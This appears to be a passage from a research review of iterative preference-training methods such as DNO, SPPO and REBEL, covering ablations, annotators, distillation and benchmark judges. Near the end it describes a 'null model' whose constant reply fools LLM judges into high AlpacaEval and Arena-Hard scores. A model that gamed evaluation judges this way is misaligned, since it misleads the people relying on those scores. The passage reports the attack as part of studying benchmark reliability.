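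They followed the original recipe in most respects, with five samples per prompt, a six-point scale and the same look-back percentages. However, Rosset and colleagues relaxed the margin whenever the model's own response won, whereas Tsai and colleagues relaxed it only when that response beat the gold one. In the example above, this reduces DNO's ten pairs to eight. Tsai and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains small added weight matrices, and discarded degenerate samples instead of marking them as losers.

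In the main runs, Llama's LC win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 39.0%, 41.6% and then 45.3%, and Mistral's from 6.8% to 9.9%, 13.6% and then 18.4%. Offline DPO reached 37.0% for Llama and 7.1% for Mistral. Raw win rates also rose, from 35.5% to 48.3% for Llama and from 5.5% to 18.5% for Mistral. These figures can't be compared with the DNO paper's, because the judge and opponent were different. GPT-4o was also the judge here, so it may have favoured models that learned to write like it.

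Answers also grew longer, from an average of 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral. The rating step has no explicit length control, although the rubric rewards concise answers.

Tsai and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure in a separate set of Llama runs, with these results against GPT-4o:

| Variant | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
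|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9 | 41.8 | 5,324 |
| No gold responses | 37.0 | 40.9 | 2,648 |
| Only pairs that the gold response wins | 38.0 | 38.6 | 4,802 |
| Gold response always wins (SPIN rule) | 35.2 | 42.0 | 3,207 |
| No look-back | 35.0 | 41.6 | 2,489 |

Each change lowers LC win rate by 6 to 9 points. For look-back, a better-matched comparison shows a drop of 10 points. The three pair rules also rank in the same order as in the DNO paper, with the full rule first, DNO-Restrictive second and SPIN last.

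In raw win rate, however, three of the four variants are within a point of the full procedure. The fourth, which accepts only gold wins, is clearly lower. Against a second opponent, an older GPT-4 model, the same three variants had higher raw win rates than the full procedure, although their LC win rates were 14 to 19 points lower. Most of the full procedure's advantage appears only under length control, unlike in the DNO paper, where the full rule's lead over DNO-Restrictive was mostly in raw win rate and nearly vanished after the adjustment.

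The length adjustment is also odd because it normally lowers the win rate of a model that writes long answers. The full procedure had the longest answers in the table, yet only its LC win rate is higher than its raw one. Tsai and colleagues warn that they have not validated the regression for answers this long. Until someone does, the ablations are weak evidence that gold responses or comparisons won by the model improve the answers themselves.

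Look-back has somewhat better support. The run without it started from a model that had already been through supervised training, while the full procedure in the table started from the original instruct model. Tsai and colleagues therefore also compare the run without look-back to one that had look-back and the same supervised start. In that comparison, removing look-back lowered the LC win rate by 9.9 points and the raw win rate by 3.5, and both rates also fell when the opponent was the older GPT-4. They suggest that a model trained without old pairs returns to habits it had unlearned, but they did not check its answers for those habits.

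### Sample count and margin

The number of samples per prompt had little effect, even though more samples also meant many more updates. Tsai and colleagues obtained LC win rates of 44.9% with one sample, 46.0% with three, 43.9% with five and 44.2% with seven. The single-sample run had 6,733 training pairs, and the five-sample run had about ten times as many. With one sample, every pair compares the model's response with the gold response, so the result also suggests that pairs of the model's own responses added little in this setup.

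A separate sweep varied the minimum rating margin from one to five points. The LC win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%, peaking at a margin of three. As the margin rose, the number of selected pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, and the average rating of the losing responses fell from 3.7 to 0.9. At a batch size of 32, 1,815 pairs make fewer than 60 updates, but that run still scored 38.1%, 6.4 points above the starting model. Either a few dozen updates on very clear pairs are enough to produce most of the gain in this pipeline, or the score responds to some simple change that the model learns quickly.

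These results do not contradict the DNO paper's filter test, because Tsai and colleagues did not run a version without a filter. They also do not test the theory behind the margin, because a two-point gap on a rating scale does not correspond to a fixed gap in win rate.

Differences between nominally similar runs are the biggest reason for caution. Three Llama runs used the standard two-point margin with gold responses and look-back:

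| Run | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 45.3 | 48.3 | 3,786 |
| Reference run for the component ablations | 43.9 | 41.8 | 5,324 |
| Two-point run in the margin sweep | 37.7 | 42.9 | 2,931 |

The margin sweep had its own scripts and a limit of 2,000 training steps per round, and the reference run had a separate configuration. The LC scores differ by 7.6 points, about as large as the effects of most ablations. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so nobody knows how much of this difference comes from implementation and how much from chance. Where possible, they compare runs only within the same sweep, but even there differences of a few points are uncertain.

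### The value of the model's own responses

Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO raised its LC win rate by 22 points when the pairs were sampled from the model itself, and by about 5 points when they were the original UltraFeedback pairs. The starting model scored 22.9%, and the trained versions scored 44.9% and about 28%. Gao and colleagues make this comparison in a footnote, using their own result for the new pairs and a figure from Song and colleagues (2024) for the original ones.

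This comparison does not isolate the effect of on-policy sampling, because the source of the responses, the annotator and the selection rule all changed together. GPT-4 rated the original responses, while a reward model called ArmoRM rated the new ones, and Gao and colleagues kept only the best and worst of five. The 28% also comes from another paper's training run. A cleaner experiment would have ArmoRM rate the original responses too and select pairs from both sets by the same rule.

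The 44.9% also came from a single batch sampled before training began, so it is evidence for using the model's own responses but not for sampling new ones as the model changes. REBEL did sample again in later rounds, and its LC win rate went from 48.3% after the first round to 50.0% after the second and 49.7% after the third. Its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, fell from 34.5 to 30.4 and then 30.0. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting, since every round reused the same prompts. Their step-size setting also changed from round to round, so repeated prompts are only one possible cause.

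SPPO used new prompts in every round, and its LC win rate rose from 22.9% for the same starting model to 31.7%, 35.2% and 38.8%. This fits the overfitting explanation, but SPPO also had a different annotator and used only a third of the prompts in each round, so its first round had less to learn from. New samples do not guarantee progress either. When Wu and colleagues ran iterative DPO on Mistral with new samples and new prompts each round, the LC win rate was 23.8%, then 24.2%, then 22.3%.

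One ablation in the DNO re-implementation is less favourable to on-policy data. The run without gold responses, which trained only on the model's own samples, scored 37.0% LC, the same as offline DPO on filtered UltraFeedback pairs. The two runs had different amounts of training, so Tsai and colleagues do not treat this as a controlled comparison. As a better comparison, they propose training offline DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round, with the same number of updates, prompts and gold responses as the full run. If it matched the full run, sampling again in later rounds would have added nothing. Their own SPPO and online DPO runs scored below the starting model, but they searched only briefly over learning rates and draw no conclusion about either method.

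Two papers cited by Tsai and colleagues study the question more directly. *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that data coverage and quality alone do not explain the advantage of online training, and pointed to on-policy sampling as the deciding factor. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared fully online training with a semi-online version, in which the model that generates responses receives the latest weights only every few updates. The semi-online version performed about as well as fully online training, and both did much better than offline training.

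Tsai and colleagues regard DNO's sampling once per round as semi-online in this sense, but DNO goes much longer between rounds of sampling. The first round of the original DNO run had about 61,000 new pairs and a batch size of 64, which meant roughly 950 updates before the model generated new responses. SPPO used the same batch size and one pair for each of about 20,000 prompts, which meant about 310 updates. A finding about gaps of a few updates may not hold for gaps of several hundred.

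## Who supplies the judgements and the example answers

New samples provide no information about quality until an annotator compares them. A training run can gain outside ability from a better judge, text written by a stronger model, or a starting model that other developers have already tuned. A benchmark score reflects all three as well as the effect of the training method.

### What each run received

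The query counts below are estimates based on the numbers of prompts, samples and training steps.

| Run | Starting model | Annotator | Source of the annotator's judgements | Gold responses | Prompts | Annotator queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO-MD | T5X-Large, 0.77B, fine-tuned on summaries | pairwise model, 3B | 92,820 human comparisons | none | XSum news articles | 960,000 comparisons |
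| REBEL, first chat run | OpenChat-3.5, 7B | Starling reward model, 7B | GPT-4 rankings | none | Nectar | 2 scores per prompt |
| REBEL, Llama 3 run | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ArmoRM reward model, 8B | public ratings, some by GPT-4 | none | UltraFeedback | 960,000 scores |
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 or Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM pairwise model, 0.4B | public comparisons, some by GPT-4 | none | UltraFeedback | 600,000 comparisons |
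| INPO | Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning | pairwise model or reward model, 8B | public preference data | none | 60,000 public prompts | 660,000 comparisons |
| DNO | Orca-2.5, 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | unpublished | GPT-4 Turbo | UltraFeedback | 60,000 ratings of six answers |
| DNO, large run | Orca-2.5, 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | unpublished | GPT-4 Turbo | six datasets | 600,000 ratings of six answers |
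| DNO re-implementation | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | GPT-4o | unpublished | GPT-4o | UltraFeedback | 64,000 ratings of six answers |

Among the later variants, COMAL used the average of two reward models as its annotator and had no gold responses.

DNO is the only method in the table that trains on a stronger model's answers and the only one that queries a GPT-4 model during training. Wu and colleagues contrast this with SPPO, which needs no strong outside supervision beyond a small preference model. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about REBEL. They add that DNO takes a lot of computation because it samples many responses per prompt, although their own Llama 3 run also sampled five per prompt.

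These contrasts hold for the training runs but not for how the annotators were trained. The Starling reward model learned from GPT-4's rankings, and the training data for ArmoRM and PairRM include UltraFeedback, whose answers GPT-4 rated. SPPO and REBEL's Llama 3 run also took their prompts from UltraFeedback, so their annotators had already been trained on GPT-4's ratings of other answers to many of the same prompts. SPPO and REBEL avoid GPT-4's text and fees, but they still rely indirectly on some of its judgements.

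IPO-MD's annotator is the only one in the table known to have been trained entirely on human judgements. Calandriello and colleagues trained it on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and then used it to judge summaries of news articles, so its accuracy on the Reddit summaries may overstate its accuracy on the news summaries.

### A better judge

Rosset and colleagues credit part of DNO's success to GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy as an annotator. They compare DNO with *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rates its own answers. Its ratings agreed with human labels 65% of the time at first and 80% in the last round. After three rounds, DNO's 7-billion-parameter model had a raw win rate of 25.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 20.4% for the larger model. Both projects used UltraFeedback and similar rating instructions, but DNO also had gold responses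 and a different starting model, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the judge.

Tsai and colleagues come closer. In two runs they had a bigger open-weight relative of the student rate the answers in place of GPT-4o. The Llama student's annotator was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and the Mistral student's was Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. These are the results against GPT-4o after three rounds:

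| Student | LC at start | LC, open-weight annotator | LC, GPT-4o annotator | LC gain kept | Raw gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 62% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 16.3 | 18.4 | 82% | 94% |

When an older GPT-4 model replaced GPT-4o as the opponent, the Llama run kept 45% of the gain in length-controlled (LC) win rate, while the Mistral run matched the one that used GPT-4o.

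The percentages are less precise than they look, since three nominally similar Llama runs with GPT-4o as annotator scored between 37.7% and 45.3%. The open-weight run falls inside that range. GPT-4o also judged the benchmark, which may have favoured student models trained on its ratings. The Mistral run reached 16.4% after one round and did not exceed that in later rounds. Mistral Large formatted its ratings less consistently than the other annotators, and the pipeline discarded replies it could not parse. Tsai and colleagues did not count how many prompts this removed.

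Tsai and colleagues also did not record which model wrote the gold responses in these two runs. If it was GPT-4o, the student models were still learning from a proprietary model's text. They therefore claim only that an open-weight model can do the rating, and the runs do not show that the whole pipeline can use open-weight models.

A student can also outscore its annotator on raw win rate. The Llama student rated by the 70B model finished with a win rate of 47.5% against GPT-4o, compared with 39.9% for the 70B model. This is possible in principle because recognising a good answer can be easier than writing one. But the student's answers were 70% longer, and with length control its win rate was slightly lower, at 40.1% compared with the 70B model's 41.4%.

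### Distillation or self-improvement

Gold responses, unlike a judge, supply answers that the student would rarely produce. In DNO's first round, the gold response, written by GPT-4 Turbo, was the winner in half of the new training pairs. Training on these pairs directly raises the probability of GPT-4 Turbo's text relative to the student's own. Any gain from this is at least partly distillation, the transfer of a stronger model's behaviour through its outputs.

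Several results support this reading. The re-implementation lost about 7 LC points without gold responses. In the original experiments, DNO-Restrictive, in which every winner is a gold response, gained 10.9 LC points, compared with 11.8 for full DNO. Tsai and colleagues also cite *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), in which Sharma and colleagues studied pipelines that use a weaker model's answers for supervised training and then a stronger model's judgements. Most of the apparent benefit of the feedback came from the gap between the two models, and supervised training on GPT-4's answers did better than the full pipelines.

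Plain imitation worked much less well in the DNO experiments. Rosset and colleagues trained a supervised baseline on UltraFeedback's preferred answers, replacing those from other models with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The student therefore trained only on GPT-4 Turbo's text, but its LC win rate rose by only 0.9 points. If DNO's gain is distillation, it depends on contrasting the teacher's answers with the student's worse ones.

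The main reply to the distillation argument is that the student's own responses win more and more often. This is what the annotator recorded at the start of each round of the original run, with the new training pairs that followed:

| Round | Student's average rating | Gold average rating | Prompts where the best of five samples beat gold | Gold beats sample | Sample beats gold | Sample beats sample |
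|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.46 | 4.99 | 15.9% | 30,700 | 4,200 | 25,900 |
| 2 | 4.61 | 4.62 | 34.6% | 20,300 | 19,400 | 62,900 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 4.59 | 43.6% | 7,100 | 32,400 | 10,900 |

By the third round, one of the student's responses was the winner in 86% of new pairs, though DNO's margin rule inflates that share. Even the best of five samples beat the gold response on fewer than half of the prompts. In the re-implementation's Mistral run, the student's responses won 77% of third-round pairs, but most of those pairs compared two of its own samples. The gold response won 6,268 of the pairs it appeared in and lost 2,581. The Llama student did better against the gold response, winning 7,602 pairs and losing 6,057. On AlpacaEval, its final version was about level with GPT-4o, with 388 wins and 416 losses.

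The gold responses were fixed in advance, but their average rating also fell, from 4.99 to 4.59. Tsai and colleagues saw the same decline in their runs and could not tell whether later prompts were harder or the annotator was rating the gold responses relative to the answers beside them. In round 3 of the original data, DNO and DNO-Restrictive used the same third of the prompts and the same gold responses, but those responses averaged 4.59 beside DNO's samples and 4.87 beside DNO-Restrictive's. With about 20,000 prompts, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The annotator was therefore rating answers at least partly by comparison, and some of the decline reflects better answers beside the gold responses.

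Even a fair count of wins could not rule out distillation, because a student that learned the gold responses' style in round 1 would write winning answers of its own by round 3. GPT-4 Turbo also chose the winners in every round, so training on the student's own answers still passed on GPT-4 Turbo's judgement.

SPPO offers better evidence that a model can improve without a stronger model's text. Its Llama 3 run raised the LC win rate from 22.9% to 38.8% without gold responses, and PairRM only ranks answers, so it provides no text to distil. SPPO still relies on PairRM to judge which answers are good, so "self-improvement" here means only that the model writes its own candidate answers.

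Removing gold responses is also an imperfect test of how much their text contributes, because it changes both the training pairs and the context in which the annotator rates the student's samples. A cleaner test would still give the annotator the gold response but train only on pairs of the student's own samples.

### The run on 600,000 prompts

DNO's best-known result comes from its larger run, which had ten times as much supervision. The prompts included mathematics problems and general chat, and Rosset and colleagues obtained a GPT-4 Turbo answer to every one. These are the scores after each of the six rounds:

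| Round | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.8 | 7.0 | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.7 | 2,795 | 6.53 |
| 2 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 2,782 | 7.42 |
| 3 | 21.8 | 26.7 | 2,539 | 7.21 |
| 4 | 22.9 | 29.1 | 3,033 | 7.24 |
| 5 | 32.1 | 35.0 | 2,856 | 6.75 |
| 6 | 33.1 | 34.4 | 2,683 | 6.97 |

This is a gain of 22.3 points with length control and 27.4 without it. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 26 points after controlling for length, from 7% to 33%, but the 7% is the starting model's raw win rate. Its length-controlled win rate was 10.8%.

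The average MT-Bench score rose only from 6.88 to 6.97, as the score for first answers fell from 7.72 to 7.28 and the score for follow-up answers rose from 6.02 to 6.65. Continuing the starting model's supervised training for two more epochs gave a higher average, 7.13. The largest improvement in LC win rate, 9 points in round 5, coincided with a drop of half a point on MT-Bench. MT-Bench is noisy, but these scores do not suggest a broad improvement to match the AlpacaEval result. The opponent on AlpacaEval was also the model that had written the gold responses and rated the training data.

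### A better starting point

Much of a final score can come from the starting model. In the re-implementation, Tsai and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral with the same prompts, annotator, gold responses and procedure. Llama gained 13.6 LC points and Mistral 11.7, but Llama finished 27 points ahead because it had started 25 points ahead.

Other methods' scores also vary with the starting model. With PairRM as the annotator for both, SPPO reached 28.5% from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and 38.8% from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. REBEL went from 12.2% to 17.3% with OpenChat-3.5 and from 22.9% to 50.0% with Llama 3, although those two runs also differed in reward model, prompts and sampling. DNO's 33.1% and REBEL's 50.0% therefore reflect different starting models, Orca-2.5 and Llama 3, as well as different methods.

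Subtracting the starting score helps but does not make the comparison fair, because a point may be easier to gain from one starting score than from another, and a heavily tuned model may have less left to learn from a given annotator.

Supervised training before DNO does not always help. Tsai and colleagues tried it with UltraFeedback's top-rated answers. Llama finished at 44.9%, almost the same as without this step, but Mistral finished at 12.6% instead of 18.4%. The supervised step had already lowered Mistral's score before DNO began, perhaps because many of the answers came from weak 2023 models. The two-stage runs also used a slightly different training configuration, which may explain part of the difference.

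### What the supervision costs

A three-round run of the re-implementation needed about 126,000 GPT-4o calls and took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs. About half the calls produced gold responses, and each of the others rated all six candidate answers to a prompt. In each round, sampling took three to four hours, rating about two hours with parallel requests, and training six to eight hours. These times are for LoRA, so full fine-tuning would need more computing power.

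At two calls per prompt, the 600,000-prompt run would have needed about 1.2 million calls to GPT-4 Turbo. Rosset and colleagues describe the time and expense as very high. Mistakes add to both, because each round trains on samples from the previous model, so an annotation error in one round carries forward. The only remedy is to return to that round and repeat everything after it.

SPPO, INPO and IPO-MD make many more annotator queries than the 60,000-prompt DNO run, but they send them to small models on the developer's own hardware, so the number of queries is a poor guide to cost. The number of comparisons in SPPO grows roughly with the square of the number of samples, so doubling the samples from five to ten would raise it from 10 to 45 per prompt. That is affordable with a 0.4B model but would be expensive with GPT-4 Turbo, which is a practical reason to rate all the answers together,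 as DNO does.

### Ratings cannot contain a cycle

Rating all the answers at once puts them in a single order, so the ratings cannot express a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. An experiment needs an annotator that can express such a cycle to test the case for Nash-based training.

DNO's annotator, GPT-4 Turbo, could not express cyclic preferences because its ratings put each prompt's answers in a single order. Rosset and colleagues still call it a best-effort model of general preferences, since it sees the candidates side by side. An answer's rating does depend on the answers beside it, as the gold responses showed. Rating the same answers again in other combinations could therefore produce contradictory ratings, but DNO rates each prompt's answers only once.

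The reward models in REBEL's language experiments and some INPO runs cannot represent cyclic preferences either, and neither can COMAL's equally weighted average of two reward models. The benchmark results of DNO, REBEL and COMAL therefore do not test the case for general preferences, though they may provide evidence about the training procedures. Tsai and colleagues make the same point about their own DNO runs.

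IPO-MD, SPPO and the main INPO runs used true pairwise models, which take two responses and estimate which is better. A test of the Nash approach also needs the model's preferences to contain enough cycles on the training prompts. If cycles are rare, one response usually beats all the others and the Nash policy chooses it.

SPPO's schedule also means the self-play game can have little effect on training. When preferences form a cycle, self-play lowers a response's reward once the answers that beat it become common. SPPO uses each prompt in only one round, so it never remeasures a response's win rate after the policy has changed. Any such correction has to come from what the model learns on other prompts.

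The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained the same starting model with both types of annotator in their INPO experiments:

| Method | Annotator | AlpacaEval 2.0 LC | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | pairwise model | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| INPO | reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| INPO | pairwise model | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

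The pairwise model gave better results on every benchmark. On AlpacaEval, INPO gained 5.0 points from it and iterative DPO gained 0.2, but on Arena-Hard, INPO gained 3.1 and iterative DPO gained 5.4. If the improvement came from INPO's ability to handle cyclic preferences, INPO should have gained more on both.

A simpler explanation is that the pairwise model is a more accurate judge. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that Bradley-Terry reward models are correct about 70% of the time and that pairwise models clearly outperform them. Better accuracy on ordinary comparisons could raise both methods' scores even if cycles played no role.

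An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by fitting scores to the pairwise model's judgements, then training one copy of the policy on those scores and another on the judgements themselves. Both copies would have the same source of judgement, but only the second would receive the preferences that scores cannot represent.

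## What the benchmarks measure and how their judges err

GPT-4 models supply much of the training signal for these methods and also produce most of the benchmark scores. A model judge is cheap and quick, but it has biases that training can exploit without improving the answers.

### How each benchmark produces a score

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Original judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
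| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate, raw or length-controlled |
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | none | GPT-4 | average mark from 1 to 10 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | six test sets | none | none | average accuracy |

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge reads two answers in random order and picks the better one. The raw win rate is the average probability the judge gives the tested model's answer. Counting whole wins instead gives a slightly different number. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) lists the best verified model on the leaderboard in October 2024 at 51.3% by average probability and 53.8% by counted wins.

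On MT-Bench, the judge assesses each of the 160 answers on its own, writing a justification and then giving a mark. Rosset and colleagues point out that the instructions never define the marks, so the judge decides what separates a 5 from a 7. A single answer that drops from 9 to 1 lowers the average by 0.05, which is as large as some of the differences between published methods.

Arena-Hard draws its prompts from 200,000 queries to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, had GPT-4 Turbo grade the queries for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500 demanding ones. The judge first writes its own answer, then compares the two candidates and chooses one of five verdicts, ranging from "significantly better" for one candidate to "significantly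 better" for the other. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. A heavy defeat counts more than a narrow one, so the final win rate can differ from the share of prompts won.

Li, Chiang and colleagues also measured how well each benchmark separates 20 leading models from early 2024. The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap for 87.4% of model pairs on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 22.6% on MT-Bench.

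The Open LLM Leaderboard scores models without a judge. On five of its six tests, the score depends on the probabilities the model gives to listed answers. The sixth, GSM8K, checks the final number in a worked solution.

### What length control does

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced the LC win rate because judges favour long answers. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

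probability of a win = σ(model term + φ × tanh(d/s) + prompt term)

Here d is the length difference between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length helps. The tanh function flattens out, so each further paragraph matters less. The prompt term accounts for differences in prompt difficulty. The LC win rate is the average predicted probability over all prompts with the length term set to zero.

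Length control raises the scores of models that write short answers and usually lowers the scores of those that write long ones. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averages 1,140 characters per answer, compared with 2,049 for GPT-4 Turbo, and length control raises the June version's win rate from 15.8% to 30.2%. DNO's gain looks smaller with length control because the starting model wrote short answers, so its score rises, while the trained model wrote longer ones, so its score falls.

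Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by telling GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its raw win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its LC win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. That is good evidence that the benchmark can order models of very different strength, but much weaker evidence that it can order two checkpoints of the same model.

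LC win rate is still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one Llama 3 model's LC win rate between 23% and 29% just by changing the length requested in the prompt. That range is wider than many of the gaps between methods.

### When answers grow very long

In the DNO re-implementation, the average length of the Mistral model's answers grew from 1,375 characters to 2,424, then 5,365, then 7,506. Its final raw and length-controlled (LC) win rates against GPT-4o were nearly equal, so the LC regression barely corrected for a more than fivefold increase in length.

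A likely explanation is the way the regression estimates φ. Dubois and colleagues fit φ separately for each model, so it reflects whether that model does better on prompts where its answer is unusually long. If a model keeps generating text until it hits the token limit on some prompts and loses those comparisons, its longest answers are its worst, and φ can shrink to zero or turn negative. With a negative φ, setting the length term to zero raises the score of a model whose answers are too long. This would also explain why the Llama ablation run with answers averaging 5,324 characters had a higher LC win rate than raw win rate. Tsai and colleagues do not report φ, so the explanation remains untested.

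About 5% of the final Llama model's answers in the main run reportedly reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. The median answer had 2,796 characters, about a thousand fewer than the mean. Truncation was not measured for Mistral, but its answer lengths hint at runaway text too. After two rounds, the Mistral model averaged 2,951 characters on the training prompts and 5,365 on AlpacaEval. The training samples used a temperature of 0.7, while the evaluation used a temperature close to zero, which can make a model repeat itself. The prompts also differed, so decoding may explain only part of the gap.

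Imitating the teacher does not explain the growth in answer length, since GPT-4o's gold responses averaged under 1,500 characters in every round of the Mistral run. The longer answers could still contain more useful information. Testing this would require comparing answers of similar length or having people read them.

### Which versions are in use in 2026

Many papers still use the 2024 protocol. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent on AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4-0314 as the opponent on Arena-Hard v0.1. It runs the leaderboard's six tests through the LM Evaluation Harness, a standard software package. *ξ-DPO* (2026) also uses GPT-4 Turbo for both roles on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench.

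*LSC-DPO* (2026) reports that the original Arena-Hard judge is no longer available, and instead uses GPT-4.1 to judge Llama 3 models from a 2024 study of SimPO, a variant of DPO. All the preference-trained models scored below the supervised baseline on Arena-Hard, although preference training had appeared to help on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench.

Arena-Hard also has a second version, with 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists results with o3-mini as the fixed opponent for the hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. Both are much stronger than GPT-4-0314, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

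The name "AlpacaEval 2.0" can also refer to quite different measurements. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses only the first 200 prompts to save money. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses all 805, but it has GPT-4.1-mini compare each trained model's answers with those of its own untrained version. A score of 50% then means training made no overall difference, whereas in the standard protocol it means parity with GPT-4 Turbo. The same paper caps answers at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 4,000 characters of English, which would have cut off much of what the re-implementation's Mistral model wrote.

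Scores from 2024 are still useful for comparing methods that one team ran under one protocol, but they are a poor guide to how the same models would score with a newer judge. Although an opponent's saved answers can be reused for years, every new model needs new verdicts from the judge, so new methods can't be scored on the same basis once that judge is retired.

### One model, several scores

The DNO re-implementation shows how much depends on the opponent. Tsai and colleagues compared every model with GPT-4o and with GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4o judged both comparisons, and the tested model's answers were the same. These are the LC win rates:

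| Model | Against GPT-4o | Against GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, start | 31.7 | 49.6 |
| Offline DPO | 37.0 | 66.4 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0 | 61.4 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6 | 64.9 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.4 | 55.2 |

The final DNO model scores 45.3% or 70.2%, and its gain over the starting model is 13.6 or 20.5 points.

The order also changes with the opponent. In length-controlled win rate, offline DPO is behind the first two rounds of DNO against GPT-4o but ahead of them against GPT-4-0613. The length adjustment is a more likely cause than a cycle in the judge's preferences, which no single score could explain. The reversal disappears in raw win rate, where round 1 of DNO beats offline DPO by 5 points against GPT-4o and by 14 against GPT-4-0613.

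It is also hard to tell which model is better when the opponent is so strong that almost every model loses. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tried different models as the fixed opponent and found that agreement with human rankings was highest for opponents of middling strength, on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval data. The re-implementation's Mistral model started with a raw win rate of 5.5% against GPT-4o, or about 44 wins in 805 comparisons. It beat GPT-4-0613 in 19% of comparisons, so GPT-4-0613 was probably the more informative opponent.

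Changing the judge also changes the scores but may not change the ranking. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same five systems against GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large scored 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% when it judged itself, yet all three judges ranked the five systems in the same order. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which proposes a training method for cyclic preferences, likewise reports consistent rankings from GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. It also reports substantial agreement between GPT-4o-mini and a human evaluator on 500 pairs. Its three judge models all come from OpenAI, so they could share a bias that comparing them would not reveal.

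### A constant answer that beats real models

Zheng and colleagues built a "null model" that gives the same reply to every prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its length-controlled win rate was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on the first turn of MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues wrote the reply without using any of the benchmarks' prompts.

The null model's constant reply worked by interfering with how the judge processed the comparison. Constant replies that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the time, so a model is unlikely to stumble on this attack through normal preference training. The result is no evidence that the scores of DNO or any other method came from cheating, but it does mean that a high score alone cannot establish that the answers are good. Length control raised the null model's score above its raw win rate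 of 76.9% because its reply was short.

### Judges and the students of related models

A subtler problem arises when the judge is related to the model that produced the training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They fine-tuned copies of two small models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the fine-tuned models against one another.

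Their leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with the average of its win rates under both teachers. If a student wins 62% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other, the first rate is 12 points above the 50% average, a relative excess of 24%. Li, Sun and colleagues average this figure over the two students.

The score was 23.6% for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, and about zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama. The score detects only differences between judges, so a result near zero could mean that neither judge favoured its student or that both preferred similar answers. The bias was smaller when the judge was related to the teacher, at 8.9% for a model from the same series and 2.8% for one from an older series by the same company.

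The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three groups of students apart 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini students roughly halved. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from surface features that students learn from their teachers' outputs.

The kind of training mattered a great deal for judging the methods in this comparison:

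| What the student learned from | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's answers, by supervised training | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
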